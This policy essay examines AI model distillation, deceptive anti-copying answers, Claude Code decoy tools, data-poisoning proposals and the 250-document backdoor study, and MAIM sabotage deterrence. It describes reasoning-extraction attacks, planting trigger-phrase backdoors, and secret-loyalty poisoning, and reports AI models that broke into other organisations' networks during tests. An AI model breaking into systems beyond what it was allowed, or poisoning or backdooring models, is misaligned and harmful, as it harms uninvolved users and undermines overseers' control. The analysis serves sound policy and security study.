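The sensor designed for the INF Treaty is a more promising model because it let inspectors check one thing and revealed little else. However, it worked for large missiles leaving a known factory. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Agreements on AI are likely to face the same difficulty. Where inspectors need wide access to be useful, a government considering sabotage should weigh the risk that it may later be refused inspections.

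## Altered answers for rivals who copy AI models

In September 2026 three American security agencies publicly advised AI companies to deceive some of their competitors. The agencies alleged that Chinese developers were copying American AI models by sending them millions of questions and training their own models on the replies. They recommended, among other steps, that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the replies less useful. The CIA followed similar reasoning in the 1980s when it secretly supplied Soviet technology thieves with flawed goods.

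### What copying a model involves

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model (the "teacher") many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar ones. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. The most valuable outputs include reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before its final answer. A student trained on these steps learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

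Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the leading American companies forbid in their terms of use. The American company Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) sets out the company's objections to copying. A developer that copies a model gains its abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. The copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping people build biological weapons. Copying also weakens American limits on chip exports, because it lets Chinese laboratories close a gap that the limits are meant to preserve. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in preventing copying, but its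 point about safeguards does not depend on that interest.

The line between copying and normal practice is unclear, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on Anthropic's complaint. It is also unclear whether the copying is theft. A commentary published by LawAI argues that a trade-secret claim would be very unlikely to succeed and that the more serious legal question is whether the copiers used false identities to get access.

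### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns to them "with high confidence", citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

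The three agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) named six companies and alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. On 30 September, OpenAI then described a campaign it had stopped in July. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for the link.

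| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024 |
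| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of their details are hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have been counting later versions of the Chinese models. Their list for Moonshot also includes a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. These oddities do not undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI made separately, but they are a reason for caution about exactly who copied what.

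When a White House memorandum made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's allegation, but his article included no reply.

American officials regard the copying as deception. A congressional committee's report, quoted by ASIS International, accuses the copiers of obtaining the benefits of American systems "through deception". The three agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Defenders of altered answers can therefore argue that companies owe no honesty to copiers who lied to gain access.

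### What the agencies recommended

The agencies recommended three immediate actions: detecting copiers, making "targeted response changes", and sharing intelligence between companies. The second action is the deceptive one, and its stated purpose is to "attenuate the payoffs" of copying. According to CyberInsider, the detailed guidance suggests that companies subtly degrade responses when they have high confidence that they are dealing with a copier. The advisory's opening summary sets a lower threshold, referring only to "suspected" attempts.

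A company can openly stop a rival from copying its AI model by refusing the rival's requests or closing its account. Subtly altering the model's answers works only if the rival mistakes them for the model's normal output. The altered answers are therefore a form of planted disinformation. If the rival trains on them, they are also data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data an AI model learns from.

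A developer can change a model's output to give copiers less to learn from without misleading anyone. For example, OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning and states in its documentation that they are summaries.

The practical case for deception is that copiers who are openly refused know when to try something else. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place. A copier that doesn't know it has been caught may keep paying for bad data and build it into its next model. Altered answers also don't make the United States seem further ahead than it is, whereas Khrushchev's missile boasts exaggerated the Soviet position and gave Americans a reason to hurry.

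The advisory does not bind companies. But in it, three government agencies publicly endorse deceiving rival AI developers, and Chinese negotiators could cite it in any later talks.

### The decoys in Claude Code

At least one company had built something similar by then. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a debugging file had ended up in a routine update. Anthropic removed the code and blamed "human error", but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

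The programmer alex000kim (2026) described an anti-copying feature in the leaked code. Claude Code gives the model a set of tools, such as one for reading files. When the feature was on, Anthropic's servers silently added descriptions of tools that did not exist. A competitor that recorded this traffic to train its own model would also record the fake descriptions, and its model might learn to call the fake tools.

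The leak shows that Anthropic wrote the feature and could switch it on or off. It does not show whether the feature was ever on, for how long, or how many sessions it affected. It also does not show whether any rival trained on the fakes or ended up with a worse model. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, count the feature among the defences that companies have deployed, but their source is the same programmer's account of the leak. As with the CIA's flawed chips, there is good evidence of what the deceiver prepared but almost none of the effect.

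Anthropic had warned in general terms in its February statement that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It did not mention fake tools. The decoys were at least compatible with the promise to legitimate customers, because they were separate from the answers those customers received.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

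On 12 October Anthropic described a newer set of defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Early evidence, it said, suggested that they had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers:

- **Restricted reasoning.** New customers who use Claude through their own software can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation and still have Claude use its previous reasoning. Copiers had exploited such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning.
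- **Automatic blocking.** A classifier, a program that sorts requests, looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake, below 0.1 per cent.
- **Higher costs.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks.

These measures mostly restrict what copiers can get rather than deceiving them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that a customer who edits an earlier part of a conversation gets an error message. If the customer chooses to continue without the affected reasoning, Claude's reply lists what the system removed. The system drops reasoning from an unconnected account without an error message, but the help page explains this rule too. 许 writes that the classifier "blocks and repairs"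 attempts to extract reasoning, and "repairs" could mean that it rewrites some replies. None of these public descriptions mentions false answers.

The claimed reduction comes from Anthropic's own measurements and is narrower than the headline suggests. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Copiers can still learn from final answers and summaries. In a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software problems. A student model trained on summaries still scored 71.8 per cent.

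The defences also forced some developers to rewrite their software, and customers whom the classifier flags by mistake have to pay for the blocked request. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company admits that doing nothing would have been easier, since copiers are paying customers.

These burdens are at least visible, and the people who bear them can object. If the claimed reduction is roughly right, open restriction has achieved much without deception. The case for altered answers would then depend on what they add, mainly against copiers who get past the blocks.

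### Whether altered answers slow a careful rival

Experiments so far suggest that wrong answers do little to ruin a copied model. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a small model on 10,000 answers from a larger one, after replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones. The small model kept at least about 97 per cent of its normal maths score at every level. At 30 per cent, its coding score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent. Only its conversation score fell noticeably, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

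Withholding information worked better in the same study. When Jiang removed the reasoning and left only the final answers, the student's maths score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, though its coding was unaffected. Both models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and were far smaller than the leading systems, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems. But the copier was as careless as possible, training on everything it received without checking any of it.

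A rival that does check would do better still. Libon and colleagues examined a subtler defence that steers the teacher's wording towards text that a student learns poorly from. In the original tests, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent but also cut the teacher's own by 20 per cent. Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the data recovered much of the student's loss, and that a copier with a larger budget could recover nearly all of it at the defence's milder settings. They warn that an overrated defence can be worse than none because it creates a false sense of security.

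In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by modelling the contest as a game. The developer alters its model's answers, but only up to a limit, because they must stay useful to customers. The copier then chooses which answers to learn from. Against the best existing defences, student models that concentrated on the answers most useful for learning were about 50 per cent more accurate than those that learned from all answers equally. Allouah and colleagues conclude that "strong distillation remains difficult to stop".

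The three agencies recommended this deception, but they also reported that Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If the agencies are right, the realistic case is a careful copier who checks for altered answers.

Checking data still takes a copier some effort, but AI developers can check some of it far more easily than Soviet engineers could check stolen parts, because a computer can test whether a program runs or a sum is right. Advice, explanations and long arguments are harder to check, and Jiang's wrong answers did clear damage only in conversation. Altered answers may therefore work best on the abilities that matter least to the race.

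How much any of this would slow China depends on how much its developers rely on copying. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats that as the central question about Anthropic's accusations, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask it before they add restrictions. If copying only supplements a strong research programme, spoiling it will do the programme little harm. If copying is the core of the programme, as the agencies allege, even a modest loss of quality could matter, at least until the copiers switched to another company's models. Anthropic warns that this will happen unless other developers build defences too.

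### Customers flagged by mistake

Even a classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent can be wrong about many of the requests it flags if copiers are rare. In an invented example, one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 1,000 from copiers and 999 from honest customers, so about half of the flagged requests would be innocent. A company can do better by judging an account on its whole history instead of one request. But honest businesses also send large volumes of automated requests, and some of them will look like copiers.

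The harm to these customers depends on whether the company openly refuses their requests or alters the answers. A customer who gets an error message can appeal or use another service, but one who gets a subtly worse answer has no warning that anything is wrong. He may put a faulty calculation into a report, or decide that the model is bad at the task. The company might not find out either, since the people it had misled would not know to complain.

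Copiers also hide their requests among other people's. Anthropic described one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of those customers may have known they were breaking the rules, but others had perhaps just bought cheap access to a chatbot. A company that altered every answer it sent to the network would mislead them all.

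*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that too strong a defence may make a model's reasoning less helpful and affect users' trust. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a gentler design, which changes only the style of the answers that suspected copiers receive and tries to keep the content correct, on the theory that student models gain much of their skill by imitating style. This seems the easiest of the deceptive options to defend because, if it works as intended, a wrongly flagged customer would still get an accurate answer, though an oddly written one.

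The agencies' stricter wording would allow degraded answers only in high-confidence cases, which would protect more customers. But it is hardest to be confident about the copiers who disguise themselves best, so the rule would also spare some of the most skilful ones.

### Whether the copies become less safe

Anthropic objects to copying partly because copies lack safeguards. Altered answers would not restore those safeguards, and they might make a copy more dangerous to the people who use it, since some designers of these methods want the damage to make the copy untrustworthy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that discourages copying "by making the resulting student model unreliable".

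Most users of an unreliable copy would have had no part in making it. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, is one of several Chinese models available free or at low cost. A student or small business relying on it could receive errors that an American company had planted for Moonshot. They would be as blameless as the workers at a Soviet plant built from the CIA's defective plans. The risk is still narrower than with corrupted data planted on the public internet, which could reach any developer.

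There is a better safety argument for denying copiers particular dangerous skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, copied leading American models' abilities in cybersecurity, which can be used for attacks. A copy that was worse at breaking into computers would be safer. But Jiang's results give little reason to expect that wrong answers would achieve this, because the copy's coding skills survived. The wrong answers damaged its conversation, which includes much of what ordinary users want from a model. This is only weak evidence, because Jiang tested neither hacking nor safety.

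A hidden flaw could also lead a military to misjudge its own strength in a crisis, and this kind of misjudgement makes sabotage between armed rivals dangerous. Anthropic fears that copied abilities will end up in Chinese military systems. If they did, and an American company had secretly weakened them, Chinese commanders might overestimate what their systems could do.

### After the secret is out

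The Claude Code decoys became public within hours of the accidental release. alex000kim thought that anyone serious about copying could find ways around them in about an hour, and that "the real protection is probably legal, not technical". He added that code can be rewritten, but "the strategic surprise can't be un-leaked". A competitor that had collected Claude Code's traffic now knew that some of it might be fake and could recheck the data it already had.

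Altered answers can still have some effect after they are exposed, because a copier that knows about the trick may distrust everything it has collected. Gus Weiss counted on the same reaction when he proposed the CIA's flawed goods. By publishing their advice, the three agencies gave up surprise in exchange for some of this suspicion, since every copier now has official notice that answers from American models may be false. How much that slows a copier depends on how easily it can check the answers.

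Suspicion spreads more widely here than it did in the 1980s, when thieves and honest customers used separate channels. AI companies serve both through the same service, so an honest customer who reads the advisory cannot be sure whether a poor answer is an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that existing methods also leave visible traces in a model's reasoning, which erode users' trust and make the altered text statistically distinguishable from unaltered text. The paper aims to make the alterations harder to detect. If it succeeds, both copiers and customers who receive altered answers by mistake will have more trouble finding the damage.

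## Proposals to plant corrupted training data

Altered answers reach only the people who use one company's model, but corrupted training data can reach every developer who collects it. Two public proposals would still use this method, known as data poisoning, against AI developers. An American army lawyer wants the United States to secretly corrupt its rivals' military AI. An anonymous group called Poison Fountain wants website owners to corrupt the data of all AI companies, because it regards AI itself as the danger.

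### A hidden flaw in a rival's military AI

Major Aaron Conti made the military case in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (June 2025), published on Articles of War, a West Point website about the law of war. He was giving his own view, not the Army's. He argues that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that the United States should covertly corrupt the data those systems learn from. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti expects that planting such corruption would take few resources and finding it would take far more, and he thinks it could give the United States a lasting advantage "without firing a shot".

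He acknowledges that corrupted data would make mistakes more likely but would not guarantee them, and that rivals are developing ways to check their data. But he thinks suspicion alone would help, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may return to slower human decisions.

These two benefits conflict because a hidden flaw works only while the rival trusts the system. Neither benefit depends on slowing the rival's research. If Chinese engineers found the flaw during development, the discovery might delay them by months, but the United States would lose its advantage in battle. Conti's plan works best if the rival finishes the system on time and deploys it.

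The rival might then enter a crisis overestimating its own strength, which Rendall and colleagues describe as a danger of hidden sabotage. Conti also lists enemy misfires as a benefit. Misfires might help the United States during a war, but one that happened during a tense stand-off could start a war.

### Slowing everyone at once

Poison Fountain, a group that wants AI companies to collect corrupted material from the web and train on it, began in early January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports an anonymous insider's claim that the group's members work for major American AI companies. On its website, the group cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns about the technology, and says that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". The insider argues that regulation cannot stop a technology that has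 already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons."

Unlike national sabotage, this plan could delay all developers equally. That would leave their order unchanged, which matters because developers take more risks when they fear falling behind. In practice the delay would probably be unequal, because established companies have more data collected before 2026 than newcomers do, and more staff to filter what they collect now.

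If AI has spread too widely for regulation to stop it, as the insider argues, corrupted web pages cannot stop it either, because they do not affect existing models. At best they would make the next models harder to build. By announcing the project, the group also warned developers to look for its material, and Landymore notes that they may be able to remove it easily.

A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article also reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. The false summary does not show that anyone had corrupted a model's training, because a search summary can repeat a false web page that it has just retrieved.

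Three researchers at Monash University in Australia defend data poisoning on moral grounds in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026). They compare it to the sabotage workers have used in labour disputes, and suggest that it may count as civil disobedience if AI companies cause serious injustice with the state's approval. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". But Rawls meant public acts by people willing to accept the legal consequences. That description does not fit anonymous contributors well, since their material works only if nobody notices it.

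### What the October 2025 study measured

The best-known evidence that data poisoning is practical comes from a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises the study's main result, that as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden fault in a language model. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt.

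Anthropic says the team trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents. These were meant to plant a simple fault that would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The researchers measured how random the model's text became with and without the phrase.

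One hundred documents did not cause the fault reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of that larger amount.

The study does not show that corrupted data would slow a leading developer. The models behaved normally unless someone used the phrase, so the fault did not make them less capable in ordinary use. The team also did not measure how much time or money a developer would lose finding and repairing the fault.

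There are several other reasons for caution:

- The models were much smaller than today's leading systems, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at larger sizes.
- Gibberish is a relatively easy fault to cause. Earlier research found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules.
- The researchers controlled the training data. Outsiders would first have to get their material into a developer's data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.
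- Developers train their models further after this first stage, and the fault might not survive.

Some reports leave out these limits. Stuff says that 250 documents could compromise models "of any size". Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes from the research that corrupting a rival's training data would be a cheap form of sabotage. The article covers a model of national competition in AI by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, but they left data poisoning for later work.

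### Whether a government could do it lawfully

American law allows covert action abroad if the president formally approves it and the government notifies Congress. Conti argues that poisoning a rival's military data would qualify, even in peacetime. This would give legislators more control than they had over the missile-defence deception plan of the 1980s, which the Pentagon never reported to them.

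International law is less clear. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt data to hold back China's AI development. They say they are not advocating this. In their view, China's research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. But they think it would rarely need to, because corrupting data would seldom amount to a use of force.

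A more serious obstacle is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation is coercive depends mostly on its intended result. An operation meant to dictate China's choices might be coercive, while a carefully limited one might not. They conclude that international law does not rule out such operations in every case, just as it does not ban all spying. One of the precedents they cite, the Siberian pipeline explosion of the 1980s, is unproven, but their legal argument does not depend on it.

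States also disagree about whether interference can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations, whereas France said in 2019 that a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems would violate its sovereignty. Under the French approach, corrupting data on computers in China could be unlawful even if the aim were limited.

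Samuel White of the National University of Singapore writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law of war protects civilians during armed conflict, but a government would usually corrupt data long before a conflict began. If the corrupted system later caused harm, the law would govern its use in the war but not the earlier sabotage. White contrasts data corruption with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has few consequences for civilians. Corrupted data could reach civilian systems because civilian and military developers often share data, and nobody may be able to remove the corruption completely.

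Conti answers that planners should voluntarily follow the main principles of the law of war. They would target only military systems, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and design any fault to appear only in clearly military situations. These limits are better than none, but planners can choose a target without knowing who will later reuse the data. Because the operation would be secret, the public and foreign governments could not check whether planners had followed the principles.

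White looks for a firmer basis in the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which principles of humanity still protect people where no specific treaty rule applies. He would ask whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, whether they depended on the system, and whether the damage was reversible. He acknowledges that most lawyers apply the clause only in armed conflict, and that it would not supply detailed rules or a way to enforce them.

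A victim that discovered the sabotage might also consider a military response. Writing in Lawfare, Paul Stephan notes that the UN Charter gives a state the right to defend itself against an armed attack, which might include some cyber operations. In the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, he proposes that states should not respond with armed force to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury or damage. Such a rule could keep a discovered operation from leading to war, but it would also make sabotage less risky. The rule would be hard to apply if a corrupted weapon killed someone years later.

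Private participants face different legal risks. The Monash researchers say such participants would probably break AI companies' terms of service and might face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse laws, though the legal position is unclear.

### Damage to people outside the race

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, examines the danger to states whose AI learns from corrupted data. Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many" risk because defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models for secret work, and power companies and government offices reuse many of the same components. A saboteur might therefore reach a classified system without breaking into it, because its own developers would bring in the corrupted material.

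Corrupted data could also harm the saboteur's own country. Conti concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. The risk would be smaller if American agents corrupted a private dataset inside a foreign military laboratory, but even that data might later spread to other users.

Poison Fountain's members could not control who collected their material from the open web. The largest developers are probably the best protected. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter their data, whereas the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A campaign against the leading companies could therefore harm organisations outside the race more than the companies it targets.

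Hershkovitz also warns that a planted fault could lie dormant until a crisis and then be mistaken for an ordinary error. He describes a "deterrence deficit", in which a government cannot threaten to punish sabotage that it has not detected. Secrecy also limits data poisoning as a step in deterrence, because a fault cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

Much of the memorandum describes hypothetical events. Its four main cases include a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 and a study of dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin. These cases support the warning about unreliable systems, but none shows a government delaying a rival's AI programme.

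### As capable, but less reliable

Corrupting training data for the sake of safety may produce a model that is just as capable at most tasks but wrong in ways its developer has not noticed, rather than the weaker model the saboteur presumably wanted. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation. These models were more likely to give harmful medical information but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so a company relying on those tests would have had no reason to delay release.

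It may also be hard to confine the damage to chosen military situations, as Conti hopes to do. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) found that further training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour unpredictably in unrelated areas, and that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this.

Some safety researchers consider data poisoning a possible cause of catastrophe. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses the risk that someone could use it to give an advanced AI secret loyalties and then seize power with its help. Poison Fountain does not propose this, but it encourages people to practise a form of attack that others worried about AI are trying to prevent.

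Poison Fountain's answer follows from its view that machine intelligence is itself the threat. If that is right, a damaged model is better than a working one, and frequent failures might discourage companies from building larger models. But this would make people safer only if users noticed the failures and stopped relying on the model. The Monash researchers, who are sympathetic to data poisoning, warn that people trust AI too much even when its answers are inconsistent or misleading.

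Conti accepts that data poisoning could reduce trust in AI around the world. He thinks protecting the country and its soldiers justifies this risk if lawyers and officials supervise the operation closely. That argument is strongest for a system built to target American troops, but it gives little support to corrupting the data of civilian developers, since many of the people their models serve pose no threat.

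### Closed laboratories

Fear of corrupted data could also make developers more secretive. Hershkovitz recommends that they record where data comes from, examine outside suppliers and restrict what insiders can do. These are sensible precautions, but a frightened developer might go further by refusing to share data and distrusting foreign colleagues. Conti's suggestion to exploit the international movement of AI researchers gives Chinese laboratories a reason to do so. A scientist with American connections might come under suspicion without having done anything wrong, and rivals would lose one of their ways to discuss safety.

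So far this is a risk rather than an observed effect. Leading companies already keep much of their training data secret for commercial and legal reasons. Better records could even make outside inspection easier if developers let inspectors see them. Anthropic and its partners published their study despite the chance that it would encourage attackers, because they judged that it would help defenders more.

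Conti also warns that America's rivals are developing the same weapon, and he wants the United States to prepare both attacks and defences. The threat is a good reason to protect American data, but a weaker reason to corrupt anyone else's. Sabotaging Chinese systems would not make American data cleaner, and it would give China another reason to corrupt American data in return if it discovered the operation.

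## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects

Major Conti's hidden flaws would work only while a rival failed to notice them. Under a proposal from March 2025, each state would instead warn its rivals to expect sabotage if they tried to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

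### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might use it to invent weapons that could defeat everyone else's nuclear forces, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure its enemies. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger every country, including the rival's allies.

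"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the most important activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A developer only a few months ahead could then pull away so quickly that nobody caught up. The paper expects governments to attack before they have proof, because by then it might be too late to act. It also argues that such attacks are feasible, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect.

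The possible responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattack
4. Physical attack on data centres
5. Wider hostilities

They think a rough version of this stand-off already exists, since rivals can spy on one another's projects and damage them. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance which projects they would attack and how far they might go. Governments would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting these sites so heavily that rivals feared a secret bid for dominance, and inspections could be added later.

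Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival has finished its work, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as under MAD. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has since become less encouraging, because inspectors still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium.

### Telling an accident from an attack

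A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it, but covert sabotage depends on staying hidden.

Suppose a laboratory's largest training run fails after two months, and the engineers find a fault that could be a defect or sabotage. Before the run, the security staff estimated a 5 per cent chance that a rival would sabotage it and a 20 per cent chance that it would fail without sabotage. If sabotage always works, the overall chance of failure was 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. The chance that this failure was sabotage is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.24, or about 21 per cent. The staff would probably call it an accident and start again.

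Now suppose that the rival's government had publicly threatened to sabotage such runs, so the staff had put the chance of an attack at 25 per cent. The chance that the failure was an attack becomes 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20), or about 63 per cent. A threat credible enough to deter a developer therefore also makes that developer's ordinary accidents more dangerous, because its staff are more likely to mistake them for sabotage.

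| What happened | The owner thinks it was an accident | The owner thinks it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | It repairs the fault and continues | It may retaliate against a country that did nothing |
| Sabotage | It loses time but receives no warning, and may hurry to catch up | It receives the warning, and may stop or retaliate |

The rival's statements would not establish whether it was responsible, because a government could deny an attack it had carried out or claim credit for an accident to make its threats look real.

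Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a developer may hold back if it fears sabotage from anyone. That is true of the general threat, but they also say that if other communication fails, an attacker can use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This does not work if the rival mistakes the attack for an accident. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but to use it as a warning, the attacker has to give up the secrecy that made it less provocative than an open attack.

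After events in 2026, a mysterious failure could also be explained as an accidental break-in by an AI model. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) describes incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal tests. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that news of an OpenAI model hacking Australian government servers came out during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reasonably have doubted that the break-in was an accident.

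A third party might also want the two countries to blame each other. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revives the old worry that a third party could deliberately set off a war between two nuclear powers, known as a "catalytic" war, and extends it to AI systems acting on their own. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that working out who was responsible was a key need in an exercise where participants played a National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

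### Would anyone believe the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt the premise that superintelligence would bring world domination. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and it might keep up by stealing American models. Its nuclear forces might also survive whatever a superintelligence could devise. They also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest.

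| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line triggers a response | AI improves gradually, so no point is obviously the one to attack | Fully autonomous AI research is such a line, and vague threats can also deter |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A developer could hide its project, or outsiders could misjudge it | Most forecasts give rivals months or years to notice |
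| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks involving AI may be hard to trace | The threat can deter even if nobody can trace the attack |
| The victim can still retaliate | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Developers could rebuild or move their work | Protecting a project takes time and money away from research |
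| The weapons do not launch themselves | An AI could escape human control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments still regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the danger |

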